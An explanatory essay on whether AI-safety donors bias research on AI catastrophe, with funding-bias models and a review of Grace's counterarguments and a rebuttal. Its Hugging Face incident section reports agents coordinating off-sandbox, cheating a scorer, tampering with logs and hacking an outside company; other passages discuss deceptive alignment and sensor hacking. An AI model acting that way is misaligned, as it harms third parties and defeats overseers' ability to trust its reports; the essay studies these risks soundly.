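# Safety-funded research organizations that reached skeptical conclusions about AI catastrophe

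## The funders, the organizations and the claim that money decides the findings

For more than a decade, a small circle of wealthy donors has paid researchers to study whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which in this debate means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The donors give because they fear that outcome. Some of the groups that depend on their money, mainly AI Impacts, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute, have published work that makes catastrophe look less likely, further off or less well argued than their donors tend to think. This work counts against the inference, drawn by critics in politics and the technology industry, that the research comes out alarming because alarmed people pay for it.

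### The basic argument

The case for worry has many versions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) reduced it to three steps, then listed the weaknesses she saw in it. She uses "superhuman" to describe a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals. Such systems are worth money, because a customer can hand over an objective and leave the planning to the machine. Training may also produce them by accident. And a system that pursues its goals inconsistently may come under pressure to become more consistent, which is what philosophers' "coherence arguments" are about.
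2. Those goals will probably be terrible for humans, about as bad as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to point a machine reliably at what humans want, and most goals give a system some reason to gather resources and control, which puts it in conflict with everyone else. A harmful goal can also look fine for a while. An AI with the sole aim of maximizing a company's revenue might earn the firm a good deal before it had the influence to pursue revenue at society's expense.
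3. Such systems will probably prevail. They might do it quickly, through new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or slowly, by piling up wealth and power that their greater intelligence helps them to get.

A critic needs to refute only one of these steps to defeat the argument. That would not show that the world is safe, because a different argument might still be sound.

### Who pays, and whom

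Most safety-motivated funders, who pay for AI research because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, have ties to effective altruism. This movement grew up around Oxford philosophers such as William MacAskill and urges people to give where reasoning and evidence suggest money does the most good.

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It began as GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy and took its present name in November 2025, according to The Next Web, and it is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna explained the couple's interest in AI by comparing it to nuclear power. She said early accidents led the United States to regulate that industry nearly out of existence,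 and that more thoughtful rules beforehand might have left it room to grow, which suggests she wants AI to succeed. The couple also put $30 million into the nonprofit of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in its rival Anthropic in 2021. They moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any impression of a conflict of interest.

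Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, donates directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where "recommenders" assess the applicants. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), admitted in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he didn't have time to investigate every promising group seriously and relied on heuristics. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another large donor until FTX collapsed in 2022. A US court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

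The next big source of funding may be Anthropic's staff. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Nobody yet knows how much of the pledged money will reach AI research.

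AI Impacts is the smallest and oldest of the three research groups. Grace and the AI researcher Paul Christiano started it in 2014 to gather evidence on how AI might develop and what would follow. It is best known for its surveys of machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy was among its early funders.

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, measures trends in how much computing power machine learning developers use, what it costs and how fast the results improve. Its first large grant came from Open Philanthropy that June as general support, meaning money for the whole organization that isn't tied to a particular project or result. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so there is little doubt that concern about those risks motivated it.

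Epoch AI's *Funders*, a public list of donations of $70,000 or more, covers the later funding. Coefficient Giving gave about 95 percent of the total listed through October 2026, and the rest came from Tallinn, his fund and a few others. Epoch AI also does contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and one or two investment firms, and it holds some semiconductor and AI stocks. It says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and that it seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners. Its publications are better evidence of its independence than these assurances.

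The Forecasting Research Institute, also founded in 2022, grew out of the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran large prediction contests and found that a few people, whom he named superforecasters, do unusually well year after year. The institute applies such methods to questions that matter for policy, including the danger from AI. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the institute's budget, according to *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* in The Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to effective altruism. The article gives no figure for the share.

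### The accusation

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, that AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers" and that readers should judge their statements accordingly. He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from Prohibition, between the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. He thought that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger.

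In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, widened the charge by blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by a billion dollars of effective altruist money (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has traced hundreds of organizations to a few donors. In *2024* (2024), a year-end recap for Techdirt, she described a top-down movement and put its funding at $1.6 billion.

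By September 2026, a memo attacking effective altruism as catastrophist and sectarian was circulating in the White House, according to an Axios report cited in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026). That same month, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir, accused the movement's followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

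Much of this criticism concerns lobbying and public opinion, and even if all of it is true, it does not show whether the research is sound. Other critics target the research. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, says billionaires' money influenced the research agenda, and a writer for the opinion site UnHerd called the result "an expensive work of fiction".

The charge is serious when stated carefully. It holds that a few people who share a worldview supply nearly all the money for a field, and that researchers know what those people believe. Groups that find danger hire and grow, while groups that would have found little never start. Legislators and reporters then see hundreds of organizations in agreement and take it for independent confirmation, when it may be one opinion that the same few donors have paid for many times over. None of this requires anyone to lie.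 Epoch AI's dependence on a single donor shows that the concentration of funding, at least, is real.

The sums are less reliable. Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion includes about $665 million from a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Most of the rest is Open Philanthropy spending in categories broad enough to include work on other global catastrophes. Because the total covers a whole movement, including its YouTube channels, the amount spent on research into AI danger must be much smaller.

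Donor money has also been blamed for both reassuring and alarming work on AI. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, argued in September 2026 that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive as a result. He also thinks the same fortune pays for alarming journalism. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered his claims without checking them. Moskovitz answered that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Bass may have found a real conflict of interest. But if donor money can explain a frightening report and a soothing one equally well, naming the donor explains neither, and a critic has to show how the money influenced the particular case.

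Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, suspects that alarm about AI instead serves the industry that Andreessen and Sacks want to protect from it. Tobacco companies answered unwelcome science with demands for more research, he writes, whereas AI companies flood the public with talk of future dangers.

### The reply

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg the simplest answer when he said that a risk can't be dismissed just because some wealthy people consider it serious. Andreessen partly agrees, since he wrote that impugning motives is not enough and went on to argue the merits. He and Sacks are venture capitalists, so a reader who discounts every interested party would have to discount them too. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth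 and that the grants support "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing the risks. By November 2026, people at an effective altruism conference in New York were telling AFP that the movement is not monolithic, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

Published work that runs against the donors' fears is stronger evidence that money doesn't decide the findings than assurances from a spokesperson or a conference-goer. Grace, at a group funded by safety-motivated donors, wrote one of the fullest lists of objections to the basic argument for AI catastrophe. Staff of Epoch AI argued for gradual progress, and three of them left to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters were far less worried than the AI specialists.

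A critic could reply that a donor loses little by tolerating a few mild dissenters, and may even want them for appearances. Grace, for example, ended by calling existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", so she had not rejected the idea outright. It therefore matters what each of these people doubted.

### Four doubts that people run together

Writers on both sides use "skeptic" for anyone who seems less frightened than the average AI safety researcher, so the word covers at least four positions. A person can hold any one of them without holding the others.

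Doubt about an argument is the mildest form of skepticism. Mathematicians often reject a proof but still believe the theorem, and someone can likewise think that Grace's second step fails as stated but expect a better version to turn up. Grace similarly says that a gap on her list may be one that somebody has already filled, or one that she thinks somebody probably can fill. She doesn't see how anyone would conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, but she doesn't claim that the probability is small.

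A reader can think catastrophe unlikely without objecting to any step of the argument. For example, a reader might find all three steps plausible but give each a 30 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true. The chance that all three are true is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. These numbers are invented to show how quickly the probability falls when several uncertain steps must all be true. Such a reader need not want faster AI development. Adelstein cites AI developers who see "a few-percent chance" of human extinction, and he takes that number as a reason for more precaution.

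Another doubt concerns the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or decades. Someone who doubts a fast takeoff can set aside the scenario in which a machine overpowers everyone within weeks, but the third step of the basic argument also has a slow version, in which AI systems acquire wealth and influence until humans no longer decide anything important. Christiano, the standard example, argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be slow. In 2019 he described how humans might still lose control gradually, and he has spent much of his career trying to prevent that.

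Finally, someone can support faster AI development and still think AI is dangerous. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that slowing AI down would not necessarily make it safer, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. Someone who accepted all three steps, gave catastrophe one chance in ten and expected a fast takeoff could agree with him and want the most careful developers to hurry, for fear that careless ones would otherwise get there first. Andreessen, by contrast, wants speed and also thinks the danger is a fantasy, and because he is so loud about both views, it is easy to assume that anyone who holds one holds the other. The founding of Mechanize is good evidence that three former Epoch AI researchers want automation to come sooner, but by itself it is very little evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

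## How a funder could shape conclusions, and what each way would leave behind

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe could end up with research that matches their fears by dictating conclusions, funding people who already agree with them, or funding questions that tend to have alarming answers. The same could happen if researchers withhold unwelcome results unprompted, or if those who disagree leave. Critics rarely specify which of these they mean. A skeptical paper from a funded group is strong evidence against some of them but almost none against others.

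### Dictation

In dictation, a funder gets a researcher to state a conclusion that the evidence did not lead them to. The funder has to communicate the wish, whether through a contract clause, a right to edit drafts or a remark over lunch, and the researcher has to go along with it. At least two people then know what happened, so dictation tends to leave traces, such as late changes to drafts for no scientific reason, projects that stop abruptly, and eventually someone who resigns and talks about it.

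For *No such thing as a free donation* (2022), Egeland and Pelopidas studied 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, all of which took money from nuclear arms makers or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. One former senior researcher told them about quitting because a director had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. But they judged direct censorship to be relatively rare.

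If a funder dictates conclusions, almost none of the work it funds should contradict its views. A prominent contradiction published while the funding continues is therefore strong evidence against dictation, at least if the funder cared about the topic. Grant agreements that give the funder no say over publication are also evidence against it, although they can't rule out informal pressure.

### Selection of grantees

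Selection is harder to see because every author stays honest. The funder shifts the balance of published views by choosing whom to pay. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) start from a medical disaster and work out how this could happen.

In the late 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs which suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might threaten some patients' lives, and the researchers around him tested drugs by counting deaths. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, checked whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies paid the second group. Morganroth had held his views before he worked with the companies, but their money let researchers like him publish a great deal,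 write the textbooks and sit on government advisory panels. The quicker test became the default, even among scientists who took no industry money. In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

To address the suspicion that the money swayed these doctors unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which that can't happen. Twenty researchers compare treatment A, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, with treatment B, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. A stands for leaving the patient alone, so a drug company earns nothing from the better choice.

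1. Each researcher repeatedly tries whichever treatment looks better to her, 50 to 100 times a round depending on how productive she is. She then revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new data, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
2. Researchers differ in method, so the same treatment can look better in one laboratory than in another. Each one's apparent success rates come from a normal distribution around the true rates. The variance of that distribution measures how diverse the methods are.
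3. The company pays researcher *i* if *pᵢ* > 0.45 + *T*, where *pᵢ* is the success rate that her method shows for B. With *T* at 0.03, anyone whose method puts B above 48 percent qualifies. The payment buys her *F* extra trials a round.
4. In each round there is a 2 percent chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and the chance of copying any particular person is proportional to the number of trials she runs.

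A researcher who would run 75 trials unaided runs 175 with a grant of *F* = 100, so a newcomer is more than twice as likely to copy her. Under the rules, the grant cannot directly change anyone's beliefs or method. Yet the community settled on the better treatment less often once the company started funding researchers, and even less often when the grants were larger. When all the methods were identical, the company had no effect because there was no favorable method to fund.

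Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, that rewarded the most productive researchers. This deepened the bias, since the company's grantees were now among the most productive. The independent funder helped only when it ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to support.

Step 3 is the weak point because it assumes the company knows in advance how every researcher's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, replaced this company with one that starts out ignorant, pays people, and learns from their results whom to pay again. With 100 scientists and 400 rounds, it could still prevent agreement on the truth, and where methods varied a lot it could lead the community to accept the false hypothesis. To do this, the company had to keep experimenting,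 making half its choices at random. A company that settled on its early favorites failed to bias the community. Adding a second funder that chose grantees at random slowed the drift away from the truth, so the two researchers suggest that lotteries among proposals of adequate quality are worth exploring. They acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than real science.

### How well the model fits donors who fear AI

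Holman and Bruner's mechanism needs a diversity of views, a system that rewards merit or productivity, and a funder that can fund selectively. Research on AI risk has all three. Researchers extrapolate trends, survey experts, run forecasting contests or argue from first principles, and these methods can give very different answers. Prolific groups attract staff and attention, and one donor supplies most of the money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a body to watch for signs of humans losing control of AI, recommends philanthropic money because it can be independent of the AI companies. The paper also warns that AI safety donors are not ideologically neutral, and that their assumptions could affect what the body monitors and how it frames its findings.

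The comparison with drug companies is weaker on motive. A drug company earns money from a useless drug for as long as doctors prescribe it. Donors who fear AI gain nothing comparable from being wrong, and if the danger is small, their money would do more good spent on malaria. That gives them a reason to fund people who might correct them. I expect this to reduce selection for researchers who agree with them but not eliminate it, because a sincere donor looking for good judgment can easily mistake agreement for a sign of it.

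Bias could last longer in AI risk research because it gets less feedback. A trial eventually exposed the problem with the heart drugs, but nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. Safety donors also built much of this field, which leaves fewer unfunded colleagues for a newcomer to copy. But real researchers, unlike the simulated ones, can change their methods when critics find fault, and newcomers can train at universities and companies that don't depend on these donors.

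If a funder selects researchers who already share its views, an outsider who inspects them one at a time will find nothing wrong, because their views are sincere and often older than the grant. The selection shows up when funded researchers, as a group, are more alarmed than equally competent people without such funding. If the two groups are about equally skeptical, selection is probably weak. A donor's backing known skeptics and repeatedly renewing their grants is also evidence against selection. By contrast, drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

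### Choice of questions

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner point out in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) that funders can also choose which questions get studied. The funder announces a topic, and the researcher answers the question competently and honestly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for real and even important research that misleads people by pointing to other causes of the harm its product does. For example, tobacco companies supported work on the genetic causes of cancer.

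A safety donor might pay twenty teams to work out how an AI could deceive its overseers and none to check how often past predictions of technological disaster came true. Even if all twenty reports were correct, someone who read only those would get a one-sided view of the risk.

If a funder shapes conclusions by choosing which questions get studied, counting skeptical conclusions won't reveal it, because the missing papers were never written. An outsider has to compare topics instead. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) does this for another field and reports topical biases in research with ties to industry. For AI, the best evidence against this kind of influence would be grants for questions that could easily have reassuring answers. A lopsided list of topics is weak evidence of bad faith, however, since a funder may simply be studying the problem it exists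 to address, as cancer charities do. Readers would still be wrong to treat the number of papers about a danger as an estimate of its probability.

### Self-censorship

Researchers censor themselves when they withhold or soften a conclusion for fear of losing money or standing. They might change "unlikely" to "uncertain", or leave a draft unpublished. The funder may do nothing to prompt this, and might be dismayed to find out. Nearly all of the nine think tank analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted to some form of self-censorship.

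General support gives some protection, because the donor has no single project to cancel. But not renewing it threatens everyone's salary, so an author may hold back for the sake of colleagues. *Signals in the Noise* adds that money from a narrow base of philanthropic donors can disappear faster than governments change.

Self-censorship can produce the same published record as selection, but it also creates a gap between what researchers think and what they sign. They might give more skeptical answers in an anonymous survey than under their own names, or become more outspoken soon after leaving, although a new employer may have preferences too. Blunt skeptical work by people who still need the grant is evidence that they aren't censoring themselves. It is much weaker evidence about their colleagues, because any who withheld similar views would have left no such papers.

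### Departure

Suppose five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent, for an average of 25. If the least worried one leaves, the average rises to 30 although nobody has changed their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, described this effect in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He had seen it on a mailing list, where a few hostile members drove out most of the libertarians and the discussion moved left. He also thought the remaining members might then push one another further in the same direction.

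When skeptics leave a research group, a funder can shift the group's conclusions simply by continuing to pay whoever remains. Outsiders would then see that former staff are more skeptical than current staff, and that the group's newer work reaches more alarming conclusions than its older work. If the people who leave are as worried as those who stay, or if the most alarmed leave as often as the skeptics, that is evidence against this explanation. Counting everything the group has ever published can hide the change, because the skeptics' papers stay on its website after they leave.

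Yudkowsky also thought that one conspicuous dissenter makes milder disagreement look respectable, although he told readers to treat his theory with some skepticism. If he is right, even a skeptic funded for appearances could make the others more candid.

### What one skeptical paper can show

The existence of dissent does little to establish how a funder affected conclusions. In an invented example, a donor pays for 20 papers. Under dictation, each paper has a 1 percent chance of being skeptical, because an author occasionally defies the donor. The chance is 20 percent under selection and 50 percent if money has no effect. If *p* is the chance for a single paper, the chance of at least one skeptical paper is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The other rows give the chance of an exact number of skeptical papers.

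| Skeptical papers among 20 | Dictation (1%) | Selection (20%) | No effect (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Exactly 1 | 17% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Exactly 4 | 0.004% | 22% | 0.5% |
| Exactly 10 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 18% |

Learning only that a donor's grantees have published some skeptical work is a fair reason to doubt dictation, because such work is more than five times as likely under selection. It barely helps distinguish selection from no effect. Defenders of a donor who cite a single dissenting paper have answered the charge of dictation, which is the crudest, but not the more plausible charge of selection.

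The full count is far more informative. Four skeptical papers out of 20 are about 47 times as likely under selection as under no effect, while ten out of 20 favor no effect over selection by an even larger factor. Finding exactly one skeptical paper after checking all 20 can even strengthen the case against the funder, because that result is almost three times as likely under dictation as under selection.

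The formula rarely fits real cases neatly. It treats the papers as independent, but one skeptical researcher may write five of them. If the 20 papers came from four teams, and each team's papers all reached the same verdict, the chance of at least one skeptical paper under selection would fall from 99 to 59 percent.

The reader also needs to know how many papers the donor paid for, including those that were never published. Many organizations disclose too little for readers to find out. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) found that over a third of the top US foreign policy think tanks reveal nothing about their donors. Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, call for openness about funding as a first step.

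The hardest figure to find is the baseline, the share of similar researchers' papers that would be skeptical without the donor's money. The 50 percent in the example is invented. If only 20 percent of comparable unfunded papers were skeptical, we would expect four out of 20 from an honest and unselected field. People who find the case for AI danger silly also seldom make a career of studying it, so even unfunded specialists may be more worried than a random group of equally able scientists.

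Medicine has better baselines because many sponsors test similar products. The economist Tamar Oostrom studied double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, some funded by the maker of one of the drugs and others by governments or rival firms. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, examined 48 papers comparing sponsored with unsponsored studies. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, Cochrane found that sponsored studies more often reported that a product worked and less often reported harm. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note that the sponsored studies' methods were at least as good, so checking the quality of each study would not have revealed the difference.

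Small samples make funding effects hard to detect, even in clinical trials. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed trials of infant formula supplemented with bacteria and related ingredients. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 (80 percent) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other funding (64 percent). The reviewers found no significant association between funding and conclusions. A comparison of twenty papers on AI risk would rarely detect one either, unless the gap were very large.

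### Conclusions against the funder's interest

Many people give extra credit to a finding that its sponsor would not have wanted, and they can be right to. For example, a researcher under no pressure who reads the evidence correctly 80 percent of the time would be four times as likely to write a skeptical report when the evidence is reassuring as when it is alarming. Suppose a colleague under heavy pressure to sound alarmed writes a skeptical report only 20 percent of the time when the evidence is reassuring, and 1 percent of the time when it is alarming. His skeptical report is 20 times as likely when the evidence is reassuring. A reader learns almost nothing from his alarming reports, since he writes them 99 percent of the time when the evidence is alarming and 80 percent of the time when it is reassuring.

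A skeptical paper earns extra credit for resisting its donors only if the donors exerted pressure. Someone who cites the paper as evidence that they exert none therefore can't also give it that credit. The paper also earns no extra credit if the funder's only influence was to choose authors for the views they already held. A skeptic selected by mistake would have faced no pressure, so her paper deserves the same trust as it would if she had paid for it herself.

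It is also easy to misjudge what a funder wants. A donor may expect one answer and hope for another, and someone who fears extinction would presumably be glad to learn that it is unlikely. Authors have interests of their own, because dissent can win them readers, a reputation for independence or a job at an AI company. Surprising dissent also spreads more widely than agreement, so readers hear about a disproportionate share of it.

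Studies sometimes produce results their funders don't want, even when the funders have an obvious financial stake. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 24 of the 303 trials funded only by industry did not favor the sponsor's product. The other 92 percent did, compared with about 80 percent of trials with mixed funding. Industry-funded researchers also played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs. They deserve credit for that, but the trial's random assignment of patients and its count of deaths gave doctors a better reason to believe the result than the source of the researchers' funding did.

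## AI Impacts and its objections to the basic argument for AI catastrophe

AXRP's podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) mentions that Grace was looking for weak points in the case for AI catastrophe, at least a year before she published her list of them. She dated her essay 31 August 2022, and AI Impacts (2022), the donor-funded group she runs, posted it on its blog that October under the line "Sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument for AI risk." Two of the sixteen concern the claim that superhuman AI will pursue goals, four the claim that those goals will be terrible, and nine the claim that the machines will prevail, while the last concerns the whole argument. After each one, Grace describes what the world might look like if she is right, so later readers can check whether she was.

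Two AI safety researchers, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, replied the same month in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They say that earlier writers had already filled most of the gaps, or that the gaps disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In their version, people keep building more capable systems until some of them could disempower humanity, and today's methods of making AI do what people want are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe when that happens. They make no claim about when people will build such systems.

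### Whether the machines would pursue goals

People call very different systems "goal-directed", and Grace thinks the argument needs a particular kind, the utility maximizer. A utility maximizer always takes the action that, given its beliefs, scores best on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are. It has some reason to want control of almost everything, because almost everything could help or hinder it. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

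No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculation is too large. Grace instead describes a range, with an ordinary thermostat near one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Plenty of useful machines might fall well short of the second system. A household robot could keep the place tidy using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It wouldn't look for new ways to tidy, and nothing inside it would push it to become more consistent.

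She doubts that buyers would want much more than this. If a maximizer with slightly wrong goals can cause a disaster, it should also cause its owner smaller problems, which would be a reason to buy something tamer. Employers likewise tend to prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company in unexpected ways.

Grace also thinks the pressures toward goal-directedness may be real but too weak to matter. The coherence arguments don't establish how fast an inconsistent agent will repair itself, or that the repair will work. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers both of those to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency involving oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It still ranks apples above bananas, bananas above pears, and pears above apples, so its preferences are no more consistent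 than before. She guesses that most repairs go better than this.

Jenner and Treutlein drop utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and they count an AI adviser and the humans who carry out its plans as one system. The danger depends on how hard the objective is. Driving from one place to another is easy enough to be safe. But if people ask for something humanity can't currently do, such as preventing every disease, a system that reliably does it has to find plans nobody has thought of. Most of those plans, they argue, include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes objectives harder over time. An AI that places election advertisements may be harmless, but once both parties have one, each wants a better one.

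That answers the complaint about vagueness. Some machines, such as the tidying robot, will have modest jobs, but Jenner and Treutlein give good reasons to think that people will also build machines for the hardest ones. Their claim that most unfamiliar ways of reaching a goal are dangerous is less well supported. A Go program finds winning plans that no human had considered, but they all consist of moves on the board because the program searches nothing else. Jenner and Treutlein also admit that they have only "fuzzy intuitions" that the crucial objectives are hard enough to create the danger. Grace's complaint that nobody has measured these forces still stands.

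### How bad the goals would be

Grace pictures human values as a region rather than a single point, because people would disagree about values even after long reflection. An AI whose values fell inside that region might produce a future no worse than one run by some other person. Incentives widen the acceptable region further, since even particularly evil people behave tolerably most of the time because it suits them. An argument for doom therefore has to show that AI won't be aligned closely enough, not only that nobody can align it perfectly.

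Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that value is fragile. If a programmer leaves boredom out of a description of what humans want, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet programs that learn from photographs don't forget noses. She shows eight computer-generated faces without picking the good ones, and admits that she once came across a generated person whose face was neon green goo. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose. Grace thinks writing values down this way was closer to the plan in 2009 than it is now.

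Jenner and Treutlein agree that errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, and a short proof supports them. Let U be how good an outcome really is and U′ the AI's measure of it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s′ is the outcome that the AI rates highest and s* is the one that is really best, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε.

The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best available.

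The errors they fear are close to zero in situations that people understand well and enormous in a few others. An AI might hack all the sensors that its overseers rely on, so that everything looks fine. Training that rewards whatever looks good to the overseers would reward this too, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. They also think the faces are a poor analogy. A program can produce a typical face by imitating existing examples, but there are no examples of work better than any human's to imitate. Searching instead for the image that a face-recognizing program rates highest doesn't produce a face.

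Grace showed that the old argument for the fragility of value doesn't apply to machines that learn from examples. Jenner and Treutlein replaced it with a better argument, which her example of faces doesn't rebut, but it matters only if an AI searches hard enough to find the situations where its measure of value is wrong. Neither side made much progress on a possibility Grace raises herself, that training could produce a system that understands its position and pretends to share human goals until it is free to pursue its own. Grace offers no argument that this is unlikely, and Jenner and Treutlein think it will probably be a big problem unless someone finds specific countermeasures.

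Grace's remaining objection to this step is that drastic schemes appeal only to those who care about the distant future. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game, for example, shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Jenner and Treutlein reply that people do have goals stretching over a century and would build AI to serve them. They add that goals that span only a few years are dangerous enough, because they expect a sufficiently capable AI could take over the world in less than one.

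### The Hugging Face incident

Two of these objections, the ones about tame reflex machines and short-term goals, imply something about how AI agents will behave. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 bears on both. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). They began to coordinate on an unauthorized message board, and over several days they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

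For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises reconstructing what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days researching together how to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, whose main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

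Grace had written that useful AI systems, if tame, would "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained". These agents looked for new ways to score and found one that went through another company's servers. A hacking test encourages unusual methods, so the incident shows little about robots that tidy houses. But a developer with ordinary commercial incentives had built agents well past the tame part of her range, which seems to weaken her hope that the market would stop short of them. Not all the agents behaved alike. The LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* includes the reasoning of one agent that worked out what another was probably doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part.

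The objection about short-term goals holds up better. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents had no goals beyond the evaluation, yet they broke into an outside company and kept at it for days. Short-term goals clearly don't ensure that a system leaves others alone. But the agents targeted only a scorer, so this doesn't refute Grace's narrower point that most goals don't require seizing everything. The incident also resembles Jenner and Treutlein's hacked sensors, in that the agents put their effort into the system that measured their work.

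All this rests on a short investigation under OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. One LessWrong commenter criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while demanding very restrictive terms. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot.

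### Whether greater intelligence would win

Grace attributes humans' dominance over other animals to knowledge passed down through many generations and to arrangements, such as banking, that let huge numbers of people cooperate. Introductions to AI risk often attribute it to greater intelligence instead. In her example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American of this century can order drinks from across the oceans. She argues that a machine somewhat cleverer than any person therefore shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, who was famous for his brilliance, joined it.

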